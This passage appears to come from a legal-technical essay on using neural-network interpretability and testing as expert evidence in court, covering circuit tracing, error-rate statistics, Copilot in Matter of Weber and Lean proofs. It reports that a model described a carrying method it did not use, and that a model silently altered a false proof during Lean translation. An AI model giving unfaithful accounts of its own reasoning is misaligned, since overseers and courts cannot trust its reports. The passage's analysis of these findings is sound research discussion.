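Researchers try to separate the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns the list of activations in a layer, x, into a much longer list of numbers called *features*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the few that remain. In a common version, training minimizes

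‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and aᵢ is the value of feature i. The first term penalizes mistakes in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the use of many features, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages of text on which it is most active. If these are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature. By mid-2024, they had extracted features from models with billions of weights.

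The label is a person's guess, and even the list of features depends partly on the tool. Barez and colleagues note that autoencoders can produce duplicate features, split one concept into several, and give different features when researchers retrain them from a new random start. So if one side's expert finds a "foreign customer" feature in the bank's network, the other side's expert could train another autoencoder on the same network and perhaps not find it.

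### A network that had learned trigonometry

The best evidence that people can read a network comes from a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 50 comes to 37. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units, a small version of the design used in today's language models.

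The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized those answers and got most other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, using a general method that it had learned in training and that nobody had written.

The method was trigonometry. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far round the circle each step goes. The network then combines the points for a and b according to the identities

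cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

which amounts to rotating by a and then by b. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the rotation then ends exactly where it started.

One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score very close to 1. This network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 on the first circle, almost as much as the correct answer, 37, but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 would score about 1.4.

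Nanda and colleagues first found correlations. The network's activations rose and fell in regular waves, a formula using only the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores, and 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. They then intervened on the network and found that it relied almost entirely on this mechanism. When they replaced those 433 units with their formulas, the network was as accurate as before. Removing the five frequencies from the scores reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

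An expert could explain that method to a jury with a drawing of a clock, and an opposing expert could repeat every test. But the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network that did only one small task, and 79 of the hidden units still did not fit the formulas well.

Later work on the same kind of arithmetic supports the idea that networks are unreadable only for now. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used mathematics suited to multiplication to analyze a network that multiplies on such a clock, and found that it uses a simple method, converting each number into an exponent and adding the exponents. For remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. Researchers had earlier found a jumble of all frequencies in such networks, which suggested a less readable method, but the paper reports that the jumble came from using mathematics suited to addition. *A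 Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method for addition in a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images.

Examining a company's current network may not explain a version it has replaced. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings could lead to qualitatively different methods for the same sums. Arithmetic is also an unusually favorable case, because researchers already knew the mathematics and could recognize it in the activations. There is no comparable theory of what makes a bank transfer fraudulent or two blurred faces the same.

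### How a language model added 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published two studies of its own language models that use *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the steps between one input and one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a *replacement model*, in which readable features do the work of the original model's hidden units.
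2. Run both models on the input in question, and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. The two now give exactly the same output for this input.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. Delete the minor contributions, then group and label the remaining features by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

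The first four steps produce only a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes the replacement model and the original may work differently. The last step provides evidence about the original.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a replacement model with 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph included an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

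The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the rough size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. Others dealt only with the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the sum again in that longer conversation and found the same features as before and no sign of carrying, so the model had not described the method it used.

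The feature for 6 plus 9 also turned up in unexpected places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To supply the year, the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the year changed to 1998. Someone who tested only inputs and outputs might never have guessed that the model used addition there.

A medical example is closer to what a court might see. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. A malpractice lawyer could use that result, but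 in another case, a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two diagnoses.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the examples they published are successes. The figure is the researchers' own impression, for prompts they chose, so a court shouldn't read it as a one-in-four chance of explaining a disputed output. It also isn't an error rate, because it doesn't measure how often a satisfying explanation was wrong.

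### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues tried to measure the gaps, mostly on a smaller model with 18 layers. Without the corrections, their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, which made the test harder than a random sample of text.

The corrections have no interpretation, so the more a graph depends on them, the less it explains. In a representative graph, readable features accounted for 80% of the influence by one measure and 61% by a stricter one. The researchers also checked whether the graphs predicted what would happen when they switched features off. The predicted and actual effects of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. That is respectable,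 but errors grew as effects passed through more layers.

The 2025 method sometimes left out the part people most wanted explained, because it did not account for *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model takes information from. When asked to pick the year World War II ended from three options, the model correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph attributed this to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct. Anthropic's researchers later extended the method to attention in a post on Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where they publish this work, though they say many questions remain open.

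Training the replacement model is expensive. Once it is trained, an experienced researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in an hour or two, according to Lindsey and colleagues, and the follow-up experiments take additional time. A company can spread the training cost over thousands of questions about its model, but a customer with one lawsuit would have to bear it all for a single case unless the company gave her the replacement model it had already trained. She would then be relying on her opponent's tool.

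These problems might shrink as the tools improve. The networks themselves may also be very complicated, which would be harder to overcome. Even after the researchers deleted the minor contributions, a graph could contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding. Even a perfect graph might therefore be as useless to a jury as the arithmetic trace, and an expert would have to simplify it. People who expect networks to become readable are betting that a short account will usually capture what matters. One did for clock arithmetic, but nobody has shown that this holds for large models in general.

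### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In the most discussed work of 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead look for concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does. Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each internal number would change each output number. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures an activation's effect on later outputs and averages it over many contexts. An activation that generally makes the model more likely to say "Texas" later would count as a representation of Texas.

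Gurnee and colleagues report that the model uses these representations for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write out, while much of its other processing happens without them. They compare this with a theory of consciousness, but a court would not need to take a view on that. The lens is attractive in practice because it might reveal a factor that a model's written reasoning left out. If a language model rejected a job applicant without mentioning her age, but the lens showed "too old" among the concepts the model was ready to express, her lawyer would want to know.

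Such a finding would still be a lead rather than proof. The lens reports an average over many contexts, while the court is concerned with one application. A model may also represent a concept that played no part in its decision, as a recruiter might notice an applicant's age and ignore it. The expert would have to change that representation for this application and see whether the decision changed. Because the lens is designed to detect concepts that the model could express in words, finding nothing would not rule out an influence of another kind.

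Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism is useful, but a judge who asks about peer review should know that the company chose the reviewers and was studying its own model. Reproduction by outsiders would help more, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* is a first step, with a small example on an openly available model.

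### Several circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Researchers often write as if each task had one circuit and each circuit had one correct interpretation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

One network had two hidden layers of three units each and answered 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Researchers found 85 different circuits inside it that could each do this perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as simple logical steps in about 536 ways on average. That made 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

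Part of the problem is that a piece of a network that passes the test by doing the job alone is not necessarily the piece that did it, much as several employees may be able to open a safe that only one of them opened. Nanda and colleagues used a stricter test when they showed that their network failed without the five frequencies. But Méloux and colleagues also started with proposed methods and checked them by intervention. They tested two ways to compute "exactly one" on the small network: "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods passed, with 159 ways to match them to the network's units, all with perfect scores.

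The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when a network learned several tasks at once, so a model that does thousands of tasks may have fewer competing explanations than these small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for large language models, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

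Whether this matters in court depends on what the expert claims. Two experts who disagree about how the bank's network combines its inputs may still agree about what it would have done if the customer had been a citizen. If that is the only question, the jury doesn't need to choose between their explanations. It does matter if one of them testifies that the network first classified her as a foreigner and then used the size of her transfer, because the other expert may be able to produce a different sequence of steps that passes the same tests.

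A network may also use different circuits for different inputs. Researchers often collect many examples of a task and look for one circuit that fits them all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of the same task could share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. An explanation based on 10,000 typical transfers may therefore be wrong about the unusual one in dispute. Attribution graphs have an advantage here because researchers draw them for a single input.

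### What an expert would have to show

No party is known to have offered a court this kind of explanation, though a trial judge could have ruled on one without publishing an opinion. The nearest decisions concern experts who used AI tools in their own work. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article from the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, cites *In re Celsius Network* as an example of courts excluding AI-generated evidence when experts failed to verify it or explain their methods. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that an expert who relies blindly on an AI tool may not be allowed to testify. That warning is relevant to interpretability experts, because a replacement model is itself a network that nobody fully understands.

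Rule 702 first requires that the testimony help the jury. If the expert can change the customer's nationality and run the bank's system again, testimony about the system's internal features may add little except confusion. It could help when the system infers her nationality from other inputs, such as her place of birth and the language of her account. If these inputs feed a common internal representation of foreign customers, an expert could change that representation directly.

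The expert would then need an error rate for the method, and none of the published figures is one. Someone could measure it by training many networks on similar data, so that some networks use nationality and others don't, and asking examiners who don't know which are which to identify the ones that do. The test would give the two error rates a judge needs: how often examiners say a network uses nationality when it doesn't, and how often they miss one that does.

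Lindsey and colleagues did something similar, though not blind, with a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have certain quirks, such as recommending chocolate in recipes. Its answer to a question about the best soup ingredient was "Chocolate". The graph included features for these quirks, but they contributed only weakly to the answer, and stronger paths bypassed them. When the researchers pushed the features in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables". A lawyer who relied on the graph alone might have told the jury that the quirk features hardly mattered.

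Replication should mean that a second team, with its own tools and a different random start, reaches the same conclusion about the same frozen network. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* rightly applies Anthropic's method to a case where researchers already know the answer. In a lawsuit, the second team would need the bank's model weights, probably under a protective order. General acceptance in the field would be harder to show. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce or prove false.

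The intervention also has to match the legal question. Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which does more than remove it, and some of their experiments needed very strong changes to produce an interesting effect. If the customer claims that the bank would have let her transfer through had she been a citizen, her expert should set the relevant features to the values they take for citizens who make similar transfers. The expert should write down the expected result in advance and run the test on the bank's own network. As a control, the expert should also change unrelated features by about the same amount. If almost any change that large lowers the score, the result isn't evidence that nationality affected the decision.

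An expert who had done this could reasonably testify that changing the foreign-customer features lowered the score from 0.9 to, say, 0.5, which is below the bank's limit of 0.6, and that the control changes did not. This claim is narrow, and the bank could check it by repeating the experiment. The bank's own expert would find it much harder to prove that nationality played no part, because the influence could lie in something the graph did not explain. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety, writing that finding nothing wrong with a model using their current methods would be only slight evidence that it was safe.

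## The view that tested outputs can stand in for an explanation

A court may not need to read a network if it can check the network's outputs instead. People who call a system "tested" may have any of three checks in mind, and the bank's fraud network can illustrate all of them:

- *Validation* measures how often a system is right on cases with known answers. The bank runs its network on several thousand old transfers that investigators have already classified as honest or fraudulent, and counts the mistakes.
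- *Reproduction* means running the same system on the same input and comparing the results. An expert enters the disputed transfer again and gets 0.68 again.
- *Output verification* means checking one particular output by means that don't depend on the system. An investigator phones the account holder, who was in hospital that day and made no transfer.

Lawyers can easily mistake one check for another. The network would give 0.68 every time even if the transfer was honest, so getting the same score on a rerun is no evidence of fraud. A good record on old transfers is some evidence, but the phone call is the only check on what happened to this account.

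### Medicines that work unexplained

The case for relying on tests is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people would say doctors should have withheld either drug until someone could explain it. Measuring instruments are a slightly weaker precedent, because an engineer can explain a radar speed gun even if the police officer who uses it cannot.

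Explanations can also be persuasive and wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than people who took neither, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there is usually a theory of why each should work. A court that always preferred an expert with an explanation to a system with a good test record could likewise trust a plausible but false theory over more reliable results.

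Critics of this view often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the other models, but Rich Caruana and his colleagues found that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

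Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual treatment, which is what its developers had trained it to do. The hospital would have used it to predict who would die without that treatment, and nobody had validated it for that. This is a good reply, but it depends on someone noticing the difference, which is easier with a readable model. A less accurate system might even lead to better treatment if doctors understood it well enough to know when to overrule it.

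The comparison with medicine is weaker for courts in two other ways. Doctors and patients often find out whether a treatment worked, so they have some chance of discovering a bad one. Courts seldom learn afterwards whether a face match was right, and a conviction tends to end the search for anyone else. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions after trials on patients who have them, whereas police may be free to run a face recognition system on any image.

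### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers met a similar problem in computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from two definitions by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that justify the result. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. Durán and Formanek add that knowing the steps requires having access to them and being able to survey them, meaning to check every one. The owner of a large language model has access to every step but could not survey them all.

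Durán and Formanek adapt Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine raises the probability that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not. On this view, scientists can be justified in believing a computed result even if no one has examined every step of the computation. If justification required examining every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most of what they compute.

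Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, applies Goldman's theory to simulations. Under Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in a belief without being able to show that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods by which they judge a simulation reliable. This makes their theory more useful to lawyers than Goldman's, because Rule 702 also requires the proponent to show reliability.

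They name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation
- agreement among differently built models
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source of reliability by itself, and verification and validation a stronger one, but they offer no way to measure how much reliability each provides.

Their theory applies only partly to neural networks. They use "verification" to mean showing that a program correctly solves the equations of its model, not checking one output. A programmer can do this for a weather simulation because physicists wrote the equations. There are no such equations for whether two photographs show the same person, so a party offering a face match has to rely much more on validation. The proposed Rule 707 makes some allowance for validation studies.

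Agreement among models may also be weaker evidence for neural networks than for simulations. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing movement between populations. When models this different agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of how one of them was built. Two face recognition networks trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes, so the second network's agreement may add little.

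### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the bank tests its network on 300 independent transfers and it makes no mistakes. Its error rate could still be above zero. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians calculate a 95% upper bound by finding the error rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

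The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without an error, the bound is about 0.01, which supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1% but nothing stronger. A network that was wrong 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests about once in 20 attempts. If the bank's network had made one mistake in the 300 tests, the bound would be about 1.6%.

A company needs many tests to support a claim of a very low error rate. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 tests without an error. A face recognition company can appear to reach that number with only 776 photographs of different people, which make just over 300,000 pairs. But each photograph appears in 775 of those pairs, so one unusual face could affect hundreds of results. The formula assumes independent tests, so an opposing expert should ask how many different people and cameras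 the company used. The test cases must also resemble the cases the system is used for, which some validation studies have failed to ensure.

A single accuracy figure can mislead even when the test was large. If one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that labels every transfer legitimate is right 99.9% of the time and catches no fraud. A court needs to know separately how often the system misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms.

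### From an error rate to the chance that a match is right

These two rates determine how much a match should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule gives the relation most simply in terms of odds:

odds after the match = odds before the match × P(match | same person) / P(match | different person)

P(match | same person) is the probability of a match if the two images show the same person. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the probative force of the match.

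Suppose the police try to identify a man in a video by searching a database that contains him and a million other people. The system always matches the right person, and it wrongly matches a different person once in 100,000 comparisons, so the likelihood ratio is 100,000. But the search compares the video with a million wrong people, so it should produce about ten false matches along with the right one. If the police have no other evidence, each match has about a one in eleven chance of being right. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 1,000,000 multiplied by 100,000 become 1 to 10.

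An expert could truthfully testify that the system matches the wrong person only once in 100,000 comparisons. Jurors might conclude that the chance that the defendant is the wrong man is also one in 100,000, when on this evidence it is ten in eleven. The chance is even higher if the man in the video may not be in the database. If he is there only half the time, about 20 in 21 matches will be wrong over many such searches.

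The same match becomes much stronger when other evidence has already narrowed the field:

| Other people who could be the man in the video | Odds before the match | Odds after the match | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | 5,000 to 1 | 99.98% |

The table assumes that, before the match, everyone in the group was equally likely to be the man. It also assumes the false-match rate is the same for everyone who remains, which would be wrong if his brother were among them. Most importantly, the evidence that narrows the group must come from outside the search. The police cannot start with a million people, pick one because of the match, and then present him as one of 20 suspects.

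### Asking Copilot again

The New York case *Matter of Weber* (2024) shows what reproduction can and cannot achieve when the software is a language model. Jonathan Schopf, a judge in a court for wills and trusts, had to decide whether a trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas years before she did. The beneficiary, her nephew, called Charles Ranson as an expert on his losses. Ranson estimated what $250,000 from an early sale would have earned in an index fund, and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. On the witness stand, he could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it arrived at an answer.

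Ranson had forgotten the question he asked Copilot, so Schopf wrote his own. He asked for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021. On three court computers, Copilot returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf recognized that the differences were not large but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

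The experiment was sensible but proved less than it might seem to. The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, and some variation is normal because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the question has one right answer, at least two of them were wrong, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. Three identical answers would not have proved accuracy either. An accountant could have settled the matter through output verification, by calculating the sum from the fund's published returns.

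Ranson's evidence had worse problems than his use of Copilot. According to Schopf, Ranson calculated losses from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property, and his supplementary report left out the $485,000 from its actual sale. There was also no reason to think that the trustee would have chosen that fund. Even if Copilot's answer had been fully verified, it would have been a poor estimate of the nephew's losses, and the nephew also lost on other grounds.

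Schopf asked Copilot about itself and received the answer that experts should verify its calculations before anyone used them in court. He took this as a sign that its developers saw the need for human supervision, but a language model's accounts of itself are weak evidence. His comparison with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted software that analyzes DNA, was a better argument. That software was not a neural network, and experts had explained its formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles at a full *Frye* hearing. Nobody had offered comparable evidence about Copilot. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that it should be subject to a *Frye* hearing.

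In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on his law blog, Goldman sees no need for a special rule. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it so that the other side can check the numbers, and Goldman thinks the same duty covers an expert's questions to a chatbot. He is right that the ordinary duty would have been enough to discredit Ranson. But a spreadsheet contains the whole calculation, while a prompt lets the other side repeat the expert's query only if the same version of the chatbot is still available.

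### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of output verification, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If a network factors 8,633 into 89 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication, and it no longer matters how the network found the two numbers. Long proofs can be checked in a similar way if someone writes them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

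AI models can now write these proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from OpenAI, presents ten results that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra found, and reports that the model then translated each argument into Lean. The check still works when a model writes the proof, because a separate program applies fixed rules and would reject an invalid step whoever had written it.

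In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a larger and more mixed collection from another unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the resulting 722 manuscripts formed 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

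OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, some of which needed repairs to their proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worries about the majority without Lean proofs, some of which he thinks will contain errors. Unlike a face match, even a manuscript without a Lean proof contains a written argument, so a mathematician can look for the mistake without knowing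 anything about the network.

An argument translated into Lean can pass the check even if the original was wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean had verified the theorem, but a user might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

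Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, a claimed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to bound one quantity. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, and it reaches a weaker bound by different steps. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

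Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical writing faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than problems that no computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so mathematicians can still read one short theorem in Lean and confirm that it is the one they care about. Someone has to do this kind of check outside mathematics too. For example, the account holder's phone call establishes that she did not make the transfer, but not who did.

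### When there is no separate check

No tool can check a face match the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. The video doesn't contain a name, and if the image were clear enough for jurors to be sure, the prosecution would have little need for the network. Investigators therefore look for other evidence, such as fingerprints, phone records or an eyewitness. That evidence verifies the match only if it couldn't have gone wrong for the same reason as the match.

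An eyewitness's identification is less independent of the face search than it appears, even if she is honest and knows nothing about the network. Suppose she would normally pick out the guilty man 80% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 80. If the face search left odds of 1 to 10 that the police have the right man, her identification would seem to raise them to 8 to 1, a chance of 89%. But the network has already searched a million faces for ones that resemble the man in the video. If she would pick out an innocent look-alike 50% of the time, her likelihood ratio is only 1.6, and the chance is about 14%.

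Fingerprints would be a better check, because a man who merely looks like the culprit is no more likely than anyone else to have the culprit's fingerprints. Suppose the police use the network's match only as a lead, follow it to a man's flat, find the stolen goods there, and later find his fingerprints on the victim's safe. The prosecution can prove its case with the goods and the fingerprints, and the jury doesn't need to hear about the network.

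Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes much the same point about science, using the distinction between discovery and justification that Górski applies to legal decisions. Duede argues that philosophers have been too pessimistic about opaque networks because they overlook how scientists use them. A network is one part of a wider process of discovery, so scientists can still reach conclusions that they can justify even if the network is opaque. False leads do more harm in policing, though. In science, one may waste a month of a researcher's time, but each of the ten false matches in the constructed search is an innocent person whom the police might question or arrest.

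Other evidence often supports a match without being strong enough to replace it. Suppose phone records show that the defendant was one of 21 people near the scene. That evidence has nothing to do with his face, and it gives odds of only 1 to 20. The match then raises the odds to 5,000 to 1, so the case rests almost entirely on the claim that the system makes only one false match in 100,000. A prosecutor would be wrong to tell the jury that the phone records verified the match, because the records are equally consistent with a false match. The defense should still be able to examine how the company measured the false match rate.

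## Whether test results hold for the case in hand

A false match rate of one in 100,000 comes from a set of test photographs that does not include the one in the trial. People who would rely on testing think the rate still applies to the trial photograph if the test was good enough. Garrett and Rudin doubt that a defendant can know whether it applies without seeing how the system reached its result. Both sides accept that the rate is an average, but they disagree about whether anyone can find out how far a single case departs from it.

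### Fifty networks with the same score

A test can mislead a court if the system is later used on different data, a problem researchers call *distribution shift*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark lesions they judged cancerous, and Winkler and colleagues found that the network relied heavily on the ink. It would do well on a test with similar photographs, because the ink reflects a doctor's opinion. But a doctor who wants the network's help has not yet decided whether the lesion is cancerous, so her photographs will have no ink.

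D'Amour and colleagues focused mainly on a less obvious problem, *underspecification*. A training method is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data. The bank's fraud network was a small example, since two versions of it could fit the training examples equally well but score another transfer differently.

To measure the effect, they trained ResNet-50, the network that mistook a dragonfly for a manhole cover, 50 times on the same photographs with the same code. Only the random seed differed. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, on altered ones, and on a separate set that shows objects in varied settings and positions:

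| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Varied settings and positions | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. A network's score on ordinary photographs was a weak predictor of its score on altered ones, and a network that scored well on one alteration did not reliably score well on another.

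For a court, the drop in accuracy that all 50 networks shared matters more than the differences between them. An expert who quoted 76% for a badly pixelated image would overstate the accuracy of all of them. The alterations were the most severe of five levels, so a mild blur would reduce accuracy less. The differences between the networks matter when a company tests one version and uses another, because retraining with the same code and data can change how a network handles poor images.

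The experiment also shows that an average reveals little about one output. Any two of the 50 networks gave different answers for about 16% of the ordinary photographs, although they were equally accurate overall. On the photographs with varied settings, they disagreed about half the time. A random number therefore partly determines which photographs a network gets wrong, and one version might misidentify a person whom another with the same error rate would not.

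D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects when they trained ten networks to detect eye disease in diabetic patients, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were equally trustworthy for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in trustworthiness for the new one. Ten networks for skin conditions also varied in how well they did on different skin types. That evidence is weaker because chance could explain the variation for every skin type but one, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

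These networks date from 2020, and better ones reduce the problem. A larger network in the same study got 86% of ordinary photographs right and 56% of pixelated ones. But its accuracy on photographs with altered contrast still varied by 1.9 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

### Error rates for faces

The best recent figures on facial recognition come from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which tests products without examining their design. These products now generally use deep networks. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs.

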